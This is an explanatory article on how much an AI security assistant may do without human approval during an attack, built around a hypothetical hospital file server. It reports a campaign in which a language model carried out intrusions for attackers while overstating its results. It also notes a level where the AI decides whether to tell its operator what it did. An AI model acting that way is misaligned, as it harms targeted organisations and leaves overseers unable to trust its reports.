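# How much an AI defensive assistant should decide for itself during an attack

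## What the assistant does and how autonomy is graded

An AI defensive assistant is an AI system that detects, investigates or responds to attacks on behalf of a human operator. The operator remains responsible for the defended system, which is usually a computer network. In larger organisations the operator works in a security operations centre, the team that watches the organisation's systems and responds to attacks. Some assistants only advise, others prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it, and some act alone within limits the operator has set. The level of autonomy is how far the assistant may go with a given kind of action before a human must approve it.

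Engineers have graded such permissions since the 1970s, first for undersea vehicles and later for aircraft, power plants and computer networks. Their scales differ, partly because they measure different things.

At 02:10 in a hypothetical hospital, a file server that normally exchanges data with a few dozen machines starts contacting hundreds. One ward opens its patient records through that server. The assistant can isolate the server by cutting it off from the network, but the ward then has no records until somebody reconnects the server. Or the assistant can wake the only analyst on duty, who will need some minutes to reach a screen and work out what is happening. The cause may be ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. It may also be a backup job that a contractor moved to 02:10 without telling anyone,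 in which case isolating the server harms the ward without protecting anyone.

### From alert to recovery

The work begins with an alert, a message from a monitoring tool that some activity matches a known attack or departs from what is normal for that machine. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual tools. Security information and event management (SIEM) gathers event logs from servers, laptops and firewalls in one place and searches them for suspicious combinations. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) watches each endpoint, such as a laptop or server, and can cut it off from the network. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) runs playbooks, which are fixed sequences of responses to familiar events. Most teams have a playbook for phishing emails, which trick readers into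 giving away a password or opening a malicious file.

Somebody then has to sort the alerts, which analysts call triage. Many alerts are false positives, meaning harmless activity that a tool treats as an attack. Mohsin and colleagues cite false-positive rates of 80%, 90% and up to 99% at different points in the same paper. They also cite a survey in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. The false-positive rates vary too widely to give a precise figure, but they suggest that an alert taken alone is weak evidence of an attack.

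The assistant investigates the alert to work out what is happening. At the hospital, it would look up which program on the server opens the connections, which account runs that program, where the account last logged in from, and whether the machines at the other end show anything odd. The worry is lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one compromised machine to others. The time an intruder takes to make the first such move, called breakout time, can be shorter than the time a sleeping person needs to wake and read a log. Sometimes the assistant has little information to work with, because the attacker exploits a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about (a zero-day) and no earlier case resembles it.

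Containment limits the attack, for example by isolating the server or disabling an account, but leaves the intruder's software in place. Recovery includes removing that software, closing the way in, restoring files from a backup and reconnecting the server, and the ward gets its records back only then. Most of the argument about autonomy concerns containment, because investigation mostly reads data while containment takes away something people were using. The approval delay is the time between the assistant's request for permission and the operator's decision. Even when the assistant can act without asking, the operator can override it, which means blocking, stopping or reversing what it does.

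### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out the best-known scale of autonomy in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Murky water and signal delays made it hard to steer every movement by hand, and no robot of the time could do a whole job unaided, so engineers needed terms for the arrangements between full manual control and full autonomy. The levels below follow the shorter wording in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

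| Level | Who does what | The file server at 02:10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no help | The analyst spots the traffic herself and does everything by hand |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options | The assistant lists every response open to her, including doing nothing |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | It lists two: isolate the server, or block only its new connections |
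| 4 | The computer suggests one option | It recommends isolation, and she carries it out |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves | It isolates the server once she agrees |
| 6 | The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | It announces isolation for 02:13 and goes ahead unless she cancels |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the human | It isolates the server at 02:10 and rings her |
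| 8 | The computer acts and informs the human only if asked | It isolates the server, and she learns why if she queries it |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to | It isolates the server and may or may not report the fact |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the human | It isolates the server and accepts no instruction about it |

For a hospital whose only analyst is asleep, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because it changes what happens when a call goes unanswered. The assistant leaves the server connected at level 5 but isolates it at level 6. The three minutes between announcement and action in the table are a veto window, a fixed period in which the operator can cancel the action.

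From level 7 to level 9, the assistant takes the same action on the server, and the levels differ only in how much the analyst learns about it. The scale therefore uses one number for both who acts and who is told. A hospital might reasonably want the assistant to act on its own but still want the analyst to be kept informed. Few operators would knowingly choose level 9 for any system that affects a ward.

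Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens changed the scheme in another way. They separated four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and graded each from fully manual to fully automatic. A system can be highly automated in some functions and largely manual in others. They took such care because automation, in their words, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They therefore judged a design first by its effects on the person's mental workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skill. They considered the automation's reliability and the consequences of a bad outcome second, though in a hospital those consequences would rule out some designs at once.

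In one sensible setting for the file server, the assistant might gather connection records, running programs and login histories without asking permission, since reading them disturbs no one. It also analyses them and reports that the pattern resembles ransomware but could be a backup job. It then recommends a single action, isolating the server, and leaves the choice to the analyst. Once she agrees, the system isolates the server in a second or two with no further human work. On the ten-level scale, these four steps get a single rating, "level 5".

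A second hospital's assistant could also be rated level 5 and leave the hospital in a much weaker position. Suppose its analyst sees only one line of text, "ransomware, isolate?", and two buttons. She too must approve before anything happens. But the assistant has done all the analysis and doesn't show her the evidence, so she has nothing to check its verdict against, and her approval adds little beyond delay. This design makes it easy to fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, because she never sees the other evidence. The four-function scheme shows this difference between the two hospitals.

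### Five levels for a security operations centre

Mohsin and colleagues wrote a scale specifically for security teams, with five levels numbered 0 to 4, modeled on SAE J3016, the standard that grades self-driving cars. At Level 0, analysts read logs and block addresses by hand. At Level 1, software ranks the alerts and recommends actions, and analysts decide. At Level 2, the software starts routine responses alone but waits for approval of critical ones. In their example, it begins isolating an infected endpoint by itself but needs confirmation if the target is a critical server or a privileged account. At Level 3, it removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates compromised endpoints without approval, and refers uncertain or unfamiliar cases to analysts. At Level 4, it contains ransomware, starts the recovery and updates its own detection models, while people audit the results periodically.

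The hospital's file server is clearly critical, so a Level 2 assistant would wake the analyst. It is less clear what a Level 3 assistant would do. In the paper's example for that level, the assistant isolates endpoints without approval, but elsewhere the paper limits Level 3 to low-risk incidents and sends critical cases to a human.

What sets the framework apart from the older scales is an equation for choosing the level. Mohsin and colleagues define autonomy A as a number between 0 and 1:

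A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Complexity and risk reduce autonomy, A, and trust weakens their effect. Trust is a weighted sum of how well the system explains its outputs, how well it has performed and how low its uncertainty is. The human share of the work, H, is 1 − A. Values of A between 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to Level 2, and values between 0.7 and 0.8 to Level 3.

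In an invented example, isolating the file server has a complexity of 0.5 and a risk of 0.9, each weighted at 0.5. The bracketed term is then 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. With trust at 0.4, autonomy is 1 − 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.58, which is Level 2. With trust at 0.6, it is 1 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.72, which is Level 3. This modest rise in trust moves the assistant up a level without any change in the ward.

When trust is 1, the second term vanishes and autonomy is 1 whatever the risk. This rule is questionable, because a good record makes the assistant less likely to be wrong but does not reduce the harm to patients when it is. Two smaller problems are that the stated limits on the weights let autonomy fall below zero (it is −1 when both weights, complexity and risk are 1 and trust is 0), and that some values, such as 0.65, fall between levels. It seems best to read the equation as showing whether each factor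 should raise or lower autonomy, since it is not precise enough for an operator to rely on its exact result.

The framework was also tested in a simulated maritime port of 55 virtual machines, where teams of four attackers faced ten defenders. The assistant, CyberAlly, used a language model based on OpenAI's GPT models and worked mainly at Level 2, with analysts approving major actions. The case study reports that the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and mean time to respond from eight hours to 90 minutes. In one scenario, CyberAlly isolated the industrial controllers of an autonomous train before suggesting a wider inspection, and analysts sometimes had to reverse unintended blocks. The gains are large, but the case study describes no second team defending the same port without the assistant, and it does not compare levels of autonomy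 under the same attacks. It is evidence that such an assistant can speed up a team, but it leaves open whether Level 2 was the right level of autonomy.

### Automation is a different thing from autonomy

By mid-2025, security vendors were commonly using the word "autonomous" in their advertising. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) objected to this use of the word from a robotics perspective.

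He uses "automation" to mean executing predefined steps. Autonomy requires a system to adapt by perceiving its surroundings, handling uncertainty and pursuing a goal in situations its designers never programmed. He argues that vendors who sell automation as autonomy lead customers to reduce oversight "precisely when it's most needed".

Mayoral-Vilches's main example is XBOW, an AI system for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find flaws. XBOW's maker advertised it as fully autonomous and needing no human input, but acknowledged that its security team reviewed the findings before submitting them to HackerOne, a platform that pays for reports of flaws. Mayoral-Vilches grades autonomy from Level 0 to Level 5, and a system does not qualify for Level 5 if a human can veto it at any point. He places his own product, CAI, at Level 4, so he has a stake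 in where the lines are drawn. His scale also fits tools that probe for weaknesses better than tools that defend a ward at night, and his grades for particular products date from June 2025. The distinction itself does not depend on his stake, the type of tool or those grades.

At the hospital, a rule reading "isolate any server that contacts more than 200 machines in five minutes" is automation. It would cut the ward off for a rescheduled backup as readily as for ransomware. An assistant that checks the program, the account and the backup calendar before reaching a conclusion is closer to autonomy. Yet the hospital might let the rule act alone, at level 7 of the ten-level scale, and hold the more capable assistant to level 5. What a system can do is separate from what its operator permits it to do. Mayoral-Vilches conflates the two when he counts a human veto against a system's autonomy,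 since a veto limits the system's permission but not its ability.

### The case against a single scale

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) had already distinguished self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, from self-directedness, the freedom to do it without outside control. Their myths include the beliefs that autonomy has one dimension and that it comes in clearly separated levels. An assistant with plenty of ability but little freedom will be slow, and the hospital will waste some of what it paid for. An assistant with plenty of freedom but little ability is dangerous. They were responding to a US Defense Science Board report on autonomy and were mainly concerned with military machines, but the same difficulty arises in defending a file server.

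Their deeper objection is that a level describes how a task divides between human and machine, as though each could then do its part alone. In practice the analyst's judgement depends on what the assistant shows her, and the assistant's choice depends on things that only people in the building may know, such as whether the ward printed its medication charts at midnight. Matthew Johnson, one of the article's four authors, worked with others to develop this idea into coactive design, a method that starts from how the parties rely on each other and derives the machine's features from that. Each party must be able to see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it when necessary, none of which a level number specifies. In the hospital, the assistant would display the evidence behind the word "ransomware", act in ways the analyst can predict, and let her say "block the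 new connections but leave the ward alone".

On this view, the equation H = 1 − A also looks doubtful, because it makes human involvement (H) fall by definition whenever autonomy (A) rises. But an assistant that isolates the server by itself, explains why and offers one-touch reconnection gives the analyst both more automation and more control than a console full of raw logs.

In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they describe a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and real life. They want researchers to study the problems that designers of working control rooms face instead of artificial laboratory tasks. If they are right, a hospital cannot predict how its analyst will perform from a rating such as "level 5".

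### Permissions set per action

Despite the critics' objections, the operator still has to tell the assistant what it may do at 02:10. One option is to grade each action rather than the assistant, mainly by reach, duration and reversibility. Reach is how many people and machines lose something when the assistant acts. Duration is how long the effect lasts if nobody intervenes. Reversibility is how completely and how quickly somebody can undo it. These three properties are not a published standard, and the permissions in the table are illustrations for the invented hospital.

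| Action | Reach | Duration | Reversibility | A permission that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the server's logs and memory | Nobody loses anything | Minutes | Nothing to undo | Act alone |
| Block the server's connections to machines it has never contacted before | Small; the ward keeps its records | 30 minutes unless someone renews it | Full, in seconds | Act, then inform |
| Disable the account behind the traffic | Every job that uses the account | Until someone restores it | Quick, though missed jobs must run again | Act after a short veto window |
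| Isolate the server | One ward loses its records | Until someone reconnects it | The connection returns in seconds; care given without records does not | Ask first |
| Wipe the server and restore a backup | One ward, and all work since the last backup | Permanent | None | Ask first |

The opening choice between isolating the server and waking the analyst was too narrow, because the assistant can block new connections and call her at the same time. That would slow the spread of ransomware to other machines while the ward kept working, but it would not protect the files on the server or the machines already connected to it. Undoing an action also does not always undo its effects. A technician can restore a network connection in seconds, but nobody can take back a dose that a nurse gave without seeing the patient's allergies.

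Two published frameworks set autonomy by kind of task. Mohsin and colleagues assign levels of 0.8 to 1.0 for blocking an address already known to be malicious and 0.1 to 0.3 for investigating a zero-day. Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues (2025), in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, map 29 functions of a security operations centre and define four roles for AI agents (Assistant, Auto-Pilot, Companion and Operator), so that a team can delegate one function and keep another. They usefully acknowledge that delegation creates work by adding a thirtieth function, supervising and configuring the agents. Neither framework would distinguish isolating a receptionist's laptop from isolating the ward's server, except through a general risk score.

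That score needs to be read with care, as an older experiment shows. In *Cognitive Augmentation for Network Defense*, a US Air Force thesis, Emge (2013) tested software that rated the impact of each attack from 1 to 7, where 7 meant that the target was vulnerable and could lose much data or service. The software responded alone to every alert rated at or above a threshold and left the rest to a human administrator. Emge had 19 administrators defend a small virtual network at four thresholds. At a threshold of 1 the software handled every alert, at 5 about three-quarters of them, at 6 only the most serious and at 8 none. A higher threshold therefore means less autonomy, the reverse of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

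Under Emge's rule, the machine handles the most serious attacks alone, whereas in Mohsin and colleagues' example for Level 2, the most serious cases wait for a person. Both rules make sense because "serious" refers to something different in each. Emge rated the damage the attack would do, and a damaging attack calls for a fast response. Mohsin and colleagues had in mind the importance of the machine that the response would switch off, which is a reason to ask a person first. The hospital's server scores high on both counts. A single risk figure cannot show both, so the operator needs to rate the attack and the response separately.

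Limiting each action separately is not enough, because an assistant that may isolate one laptop without asking could isolate 200 of them one at a time and close the hospital. Its permissions therefore also need a cap on total reach. Some actions should perhaps be impossible for the assistant to take. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a NATO workshop, discusses systems with lethal capacity and suggests keeping the lethal part physically separate, so that even a rogue agent cannot reach it. A hospital could separate the controls of its ventilators and infusion pumps in the same way. The report gives speed as the reason to want such agents, but it also expects them to introduce "whole new classes of errors" into critical systems, for which existing safeguards would need revision.

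### What security chiefs say they will allow

By 2026, corporate security leaders were arguing publicly about whether humans should stay in the loop. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports on that March's RSAC conference, where Francis deSouza, head of security products at Google Cloud, called a human in the loop "just too slow when you have an agentic attack", meaning one carried out by AI agents. Emma Smith, Vodafone's chief information security officer, also did not see a human in the loop as a long-term answer at scale, but for a different reason. Her team relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour and most on technical controls that it can prove work over time. Shaun Khalfan of PayPal said his company had already dropped human-led defence in "some high-confidence use cases".

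At the same conference, David Boda, chief security and resilience officer at Nationwide Building Society, said he would not let an AI agent lead his defence today. But he thought it his job to make that possible in future, because organised crime would adopt the technology too. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx, a security company, doubted that most organisations were mature enough. He said many of those he hears from could not yet support more staff, so they were in no position to hand control to AI.

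The two camps disagree less than they appear to in the quotations. Khalfan spoke of selected cases and Boda of leading the whole defence, so a hospital could agree with both by letting the assistant block new connections by itself but not run the response. "Human in the loop" also covers several arrangements. Mohsin and colleagues use "on the loop" for people who supervise and step in, and "out of the loop" for people who only audit afterwards. A security chief who rejects approval before every action may still want either of those. DeSouza has a commercial interest in the question, since DeSouza's company sells automated defence, and none of the speakers offered measurements in IT Brew's account.

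Yalon's doubt applies most strongly to the hospital. It has one analyst at night, which is the best reason to let the assistant act, but such thin staffing also makes it likely that nobody has listed which wards depend on which servers or tested what happens when a server goes down.

Randall Degges of Snyk, which makes tools for finding security flaws in code, proposed that a company log every decision its AI makes, have a human review whether they would have done the same, and remove the human as agreement approaches 100%. The log is a good idea, but agreement should be counted separately for each kind of action. An assistant might agree with its reviewers on 9,990 phishing emails out of 10,000 and on one server isolation out of three, and the overall score would still be 99.9%. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision was right, because the reviewers may make the same mistake as the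 assistant. A hospital that kept such a log would probably need years to collect enough cases to judge how well the assistant decides when to isolate a ward's server.

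## What waiting costs and what wrong action costs

Waiting for the hospital's analyst gives an intruder more time, but isolating the file server by mistake cuts the ward off from its records. The evidence on how fast attacks proceed is fairly good, and much better than the evidence on how often automatic containment goes wrong. Companies that sell security products publish most of the evidence on both questions.

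### How fast intruders move

The main figures for 2025 come from three companies. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint protection, measures breakout time. The *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, measures how long intruders take to exfiltrate, or steal, data. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the Google-owned firm's 2025 investigations, adds the time before one criminal group passes its access to another and the time before anyone notices the intrusion.

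| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | The intruder gets in | The intruder moves to another system | Mean 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds |
| Time to exfiltration (Unit 42) | The intruder gets in | Data theft is certain | Fastest quarter within 72 minutes, median two days |
| Hand-off time (Mandiant) | One group gets in | A second group has access | Median 22 seconds |
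| Dwell time (Mandiant) | The intruder gets in | Somebody detects the intrusion | Median 14 days |

According to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026), the mean of 29 minutes covers only financially motivated attackers, so it leaves out spies. CrowdStrike describes this as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a mean of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout time fell from 51 seconds to 27. CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't give the number of intrusions or how widely breakout times varied, and a hospital deciding whether to wait for its analyst needs to know both. If, for example, nine out of ten intrusions broke out after five minutes and the tenth after 245, the mean would still be 29 minutes, but an analyst who took fifteen minutes would be too late for nine of them.

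Some attackers can steal data without moving to a second machine, so breakout time does not apply to their attacks. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, describes a criminal group named SNARKY SPIDER that uses voice phishing, calling employees and posing as IT staff to persuade them to grant access. The group takes over single sign-on accounts, which open many online services with one login, and has gone from takeover to data theft in under five minutes. Disabling the account would contain such an attack, but isolating a server would do nothing. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) mentions another intrusion in which theft began within four minutes of the first access.

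Unit 42 reports that the fastest quarter of attacks reached data theft within 72 minutes in 2025, compared with 285 minutes in 2024, which makes them about four times as fast. The share of cases that reached theft in under an hour rose only from 19% to 22%. So between 19% and 25% of the 2024 cases reached theft within 72 minutes, compared with 25% of the 2025 cases, a difference of at most six percentage points. Most intrusions were far slower, and the median of two days would give the hospital's analyst time to finish her shift and brief the next analyst.

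Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and leave the ransomware to a partner. Mandiant's 22 seconds is the median time between the break-in and the hand-off to that partner, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The gap has shrunk because the first group now often installs the partner's preferred malware during the original infection. The figure doesn't measure how soon the partner uses its access. In a case described in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, roughly 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. That group went on to destroy backups and deploy ransomware. Hand-offs of this kind appeared in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

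All four clocks start when the intruder gets in, but the approval delay starts only when the assistant has noticed something and asked. That gap is often much longer than any approval delay. Organisations that discovered an intrusion themselves took about nine days, according to Help Net Security, and the median for espionage was 122 days. Cutting the approval delay from an hour to a second helps when the assistant spots an attack early, where minutes can matter a great deal, but it does nothing about an intruder nobody has noticed.

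The harm from each minute of delay also varies, and an average would hide sudden jumps. Mandiant found ransomware groups going after backups, identity services and the software that runs virtual machines, so that victims could not restore their systems without paying. If the hospital isolates its server before the intruder reaches the backups, it may lose a few hours' work, but if it acts ten minutes later, it may lose everything.

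These samples are biased. Unit 42's responders see an intrusion only after the client's own team has called for help, their clients tend to be larger organisations, and they gave extra weight to cases that reveal new trends. They would probably never see an attack that a hospital's staff stopped in the first ten minutes. All three companies also sell detection or response, so they benefit when customers worry about speed. The measurements may still be sound, and Mandiant also published the less convenient finding that dwell time rose from 11 days to 14.

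The companies disagree about how much of the speed comes from AI. Unit 42 attributes much of it to AI and reports a simulated AI-assisted attack that reached data theft in 25 minutes. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and he attributes most successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. For the hospital at 02:10, the attack's speed matters more than what causes it, unless AI is about to make the fastest attacks common.

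### An espionage campaign run mostly by a language model

A campaign detected in September 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, suggests how that could happen. A group that Anthropic assessed as sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. It targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic published an account in November, and *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis of that account by the security firm Irregular, describes how the work was divided. People chose the objectives and set rough limits. Software around Claude split the work into thousands of small tasks, and Claude scanned networks, exploited weaknesses, moved between machines and collected data.

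The intruder used ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing, and each step looked like something an engineer might do on a normal day. Only the sequence of steps showed that it was an intrusion. An operator who approves actions one at a time therefore has only weak evidence when she is asked whether to block a login. By the time the sequence is long enough to convince her, the intruder has already taken most of the steps in it.

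*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that defenders must now react to attacks that move as fast as a language model produces text. The campaign gives some reason to doubt that. Claude regularly overstated its results, claiming access it did not have or presenting public information as a discovery. People had to check whether stolen passwords worked and whether findings were worth pursuing, which slowed the attackers as waiting for approval slows defenders.

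That delay may not last. The attackers checked Claude's work because false claims wasted their time, and a more reliable model would need less checking. They could also have skipped the checks and accepted some wasted effort, whereas a defender who skips them may disconnect a hospital ward.

### How approval slows down when requests pile up

A careful analyst can fall behind even when she decides each case quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she can clear six requests an hour, or one every ten minutes on average. The simplest queue model gives the mean approval delay as

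W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ (mu) is the number of requests she can clear in an hour and λ (lambda) is the number that arrive. W includes both the wait for her attention and the ten minutes that she spends on the decision. At three arrivals an hour, W is 1/(6 − 3), a third of an hour.

| Requests an hour | Share of her time in use | Mean approval delay | Requests open on average | Chance that the intruder breaks out first |
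|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 1 | 41% |
| 5 | 83% | 60 minutes | 5 | 67% |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 11 | 81% |

From the first row to the last, the number of requests nearly doubles, but the delay grows sixfold. When several requests happen to arrive close together, an analyst who is busy half the time can catch up in her idle moments, but one who is busy 92% of the time has so few that a cluster arriving at one o'clock still delays the requests that come at three.

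The last column combines the queue with CrowdStrike's mean breakout time of 29 minutes. If breakout times and approval delays both vary as the model assumes delays do, with many short ones and a few very long ones, the chance that the intruder moves before she approves is W/(W + 29), with W in minutes. CrowdStrike published a mean but no distribution, so these percentages are only illustrative. They also understate the risk, because they assume the assistant asks for permission the instant the intruder gets in.

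Queueing theorists call this model M/M/1, and it makes strict assumptions. Requests arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. Decision times vary at random around the ten-minute mean. One analyst handles requests in the order they arrive, without tiring or taking breaks, and no request expires. The formula gives a long-run average and holds only if requests arrive more slowly than she can clear them.

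An attack breaks several of these assumptions at once. One intruder can set off dozens of alerts within minutes, so requests arrive in bursts and the real delay is longer than the formula gives. An assistant that merges related alerts into a single request shortens the delay by lowering the arrival rate. If the analyst takes urgent requests first, those wait less but the others wait longer. The delay also falls when decision times vary less. If each decision took exactly ten minutes, the mean delay would fall from 60 minutes to 35 at five arrivals an hour, and from two hours to 65 minutes at 5.5. It would still climb steeply as arrivals neared the analyst's limit of six an hour.

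If more than six requests arrive an hour, the queue keeps growing and the formula no longer applies. If she starts with an empty queue and 20 requests an hour arrive for two hours, she clears 12 of the 40 and 28 remain. A request that arrives then waits about four hours and 50 minutes for a decision. If arrivals then drop back to three an hour, the backlog shrinks by only three an hour and takes her more than nine hours to clear. The surge may come from one noisy attack, a software change that sets off the detectors, or an attacker who floods the queue on purpose.

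Adding a second analyst to the same queue would cut the mean delay at five requests an hour from 60 minutes to about 12. A hospital that can pay for only one analyst can still shorten the delay by letting the assistant handle small requests by itself, such as short blocks on new connections. If the assistant handles two of every five requests this way, the three larger ones left for the analyst wait 20 minutes on average instead of an hour.

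Mandiant, by contrast, advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as high-priority signs of a coming attack, since a minor infection may give a ransomware group immediate access. That makes sense for each alert by itself, but a hospital that follows this advice and also asks for human approval every time will lengthen the queue, and the urgent request about the file server may wait behind requests about ten infected laptops.

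### What is known about wrong containment

Some products already act to contain attacks without waiting for a person. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender security software, combines signals from several tools and can disable an account or cut off a device once it reaches a high level of confidence. The threshold sets the confidence level required for action, but only a later review of those actions can establish how often they were wrong. Independent error rates are scarce for any vendor's product.

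Usually only the vendor has enough cases to measure, but it sees its customers' networks from outside. If a product isolates a laptop by mistake and a technician reconnects it ten minutes later without telling anyone, the isolation stays on record as a success unless the vendor counts the reconnection as an error. Customers are more likely to complain when a mistake closes a hospital ward, so counting complaints would catch the worst errors and miss many small ones.

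CrowdStrike's threat hunters, who search customers' data for signs of intrusion, report that their systems produce more than 14 million leads a day and that they send customers about 36,000 notifications and alerts a year. That is about one notification for every 140,000 leads. Software and human hunters do the filtering together. CrowdStrike describes the notifications as high-fidelity, but that description doesn't specify what share proved false. An assistant that acted on raw leads and was wrong about only one harmless lead in a thousand would make around 14,000 mistakes a day.

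The same arithmetic applies to one hospital. In a hypothetical year, its assistant examines 2,000 odd but harmless events on important servers and one real ransomware attack. It correctly isolates the attacked server, but also wrongly isolates a server in one of every thousand harmless cases. The assistant has judged 1,999 of 2,001 events correctly, so its maker could advertise 99.9% accuracy. Yet it has isolated three servers, two of them by mistake. The figure that matters to the ward is the share of isolations that were wrong, which depends on how rare real attacks are as well as on how good the assistant is.

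Even that share doesn't measure harm. Wrongly isolating a receptionist's laptop for four minutes counts the same as wrongly isolating the medication server for four hours. A hospital would learn more from the hours of service lost to each kind of wrong action, together with the attacks the assistant missed. The missed attacks matter because a cautious system can score very well on wrong containment by containing very little. Requiring human approval for major actions does not prevent every wrong containment either, as CyberAlly's unintended blocks showed.

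### Two defensive errors that spread in minutes

The best-documented harm from automated defence has come from faulty security data, which vendors send to every customer within minutes. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each caused a large outage this way and published a detailed account of it.

On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a small file of detection rules for its Falcon sensor, the program that monitors customers' computers. On Windows the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault stops the whole machine. The new rules required a 21st piece of data, but the sensor supplied only 20, so it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. An error in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the file through. The company tested new versions of the sensor in stages, but it sent rule files of this type to customers all at once, including those who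 had chosen to stay one sensor version behind.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had reached about 8.5 million Windows machines. Withdrawing it kept other machines from crashing, but many that had already failed crashed again on restarting, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, which took days in some organisations. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

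Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. Its bot management system uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a program. Every five minutes, Cloudflare's software builds a file of the features the model should consider and sends it across the network, to keep up with changes in automated traffic. That morning engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows and roughly doubled the file's size. The software that handles web traffic had a fixed limit of 200 features, far above normal use, and crashed when the file exceeded it. Visitors to many sites saw error pages.

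The diagnosis took longer because the symptoms came and went. Engineers had updated only part of the database, so some of the five-minute files were good and others bad, and the network recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's staff first suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic. They stopped distributing the files, restored an earlier one, and had most traffic flowing again about three hours after the trouble began. An assistant watching the same symptoms might well have reached the same wrong diagnosis and started defending the network against a nonexistent attack.

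Software faults caused both outages, not decisions by an AI system. At CrowdStrike, a sensor read memory that it shouldn't have, and at Cloudflare, a program could not load a list. That list fed a machine-learning model, but the model's judgement of visitors played no part in the crash. Both cases are relevant to AI defensive assistants because of how the errors spread. A vendor that updates its assistant in thousands of organisations at once could spread a bad rule, or a bad habit of judgement, in the same way.

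An average error rate doesn't show whether errors happen at the same time. Suppose a thousand hospitals use the same assistant and each suffers two wrong isolations a year. If the errors fall on different nights, a neighbouring hospital can take patients while one recovers. But if one faulty update causes a thousand wrong isolations on the same night, no neighbour can help, even though the yearly average hardly changes. Limiting what each assistant may do inside its own hospital doesn't prevent this, because all of them could fail together while staying within their limits.

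The obvious remedy is to send updates in stages. A vendor tries the file on a small group of machines, waits, and continues if they keep running. But waiting is also risky. Unit 42 found that attackers start scanning for a newly announced vulnerability within 15 minutes, so a vendor that holds back a detection rule for a day leaves most of its customers without it during the first wave. A short trial would have caught the CrowdStrike file, which crashed machines almost immediately, but it would be less likely to catch a subtle mistake that an assistant makes once a week.

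### From simulator to real network

An operator without a trustworthy error rate from live networks might look for one in a simulator, where a mistaken isolation harms nobody. Most agents built to contain intrusions by themselves also learn in simulators. Dotterrer and colleagues report that developers rely mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scores well. This takes a huge number of failures, which no hospital would accept on its own network. The resulting agents are good at quick tactical choices, such as picking a containment action or changing a firewall rule, but they do badly when the choice depends on context or the network has an unfamiliar layout.

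This can happen with the hospital's file server. A simulator's designer decides what normal activity looks like, and often uses a simple program to imitate the staff. If that program never moves a backup job to 02:10, every simulated server that suddenly contacts hundreds of machines is under attack. Isolating the server always earns a good score, so the agent learns to do it without hesitation. On the real ward, the agent would be confident because the designer left out harmless cases like the moved backup.

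The designer also has to assign a penalty to each action. In the simulator, isolating a server might lose the agent a fixed number of points. On the ward, the harm depends on whether the nurses have printed the medication charts and whether a patient is about to need a drug. The agent has learned a trade-off between two numbers the designer chose, and a better learning method would fit those numbers more closely without making them more accurate.

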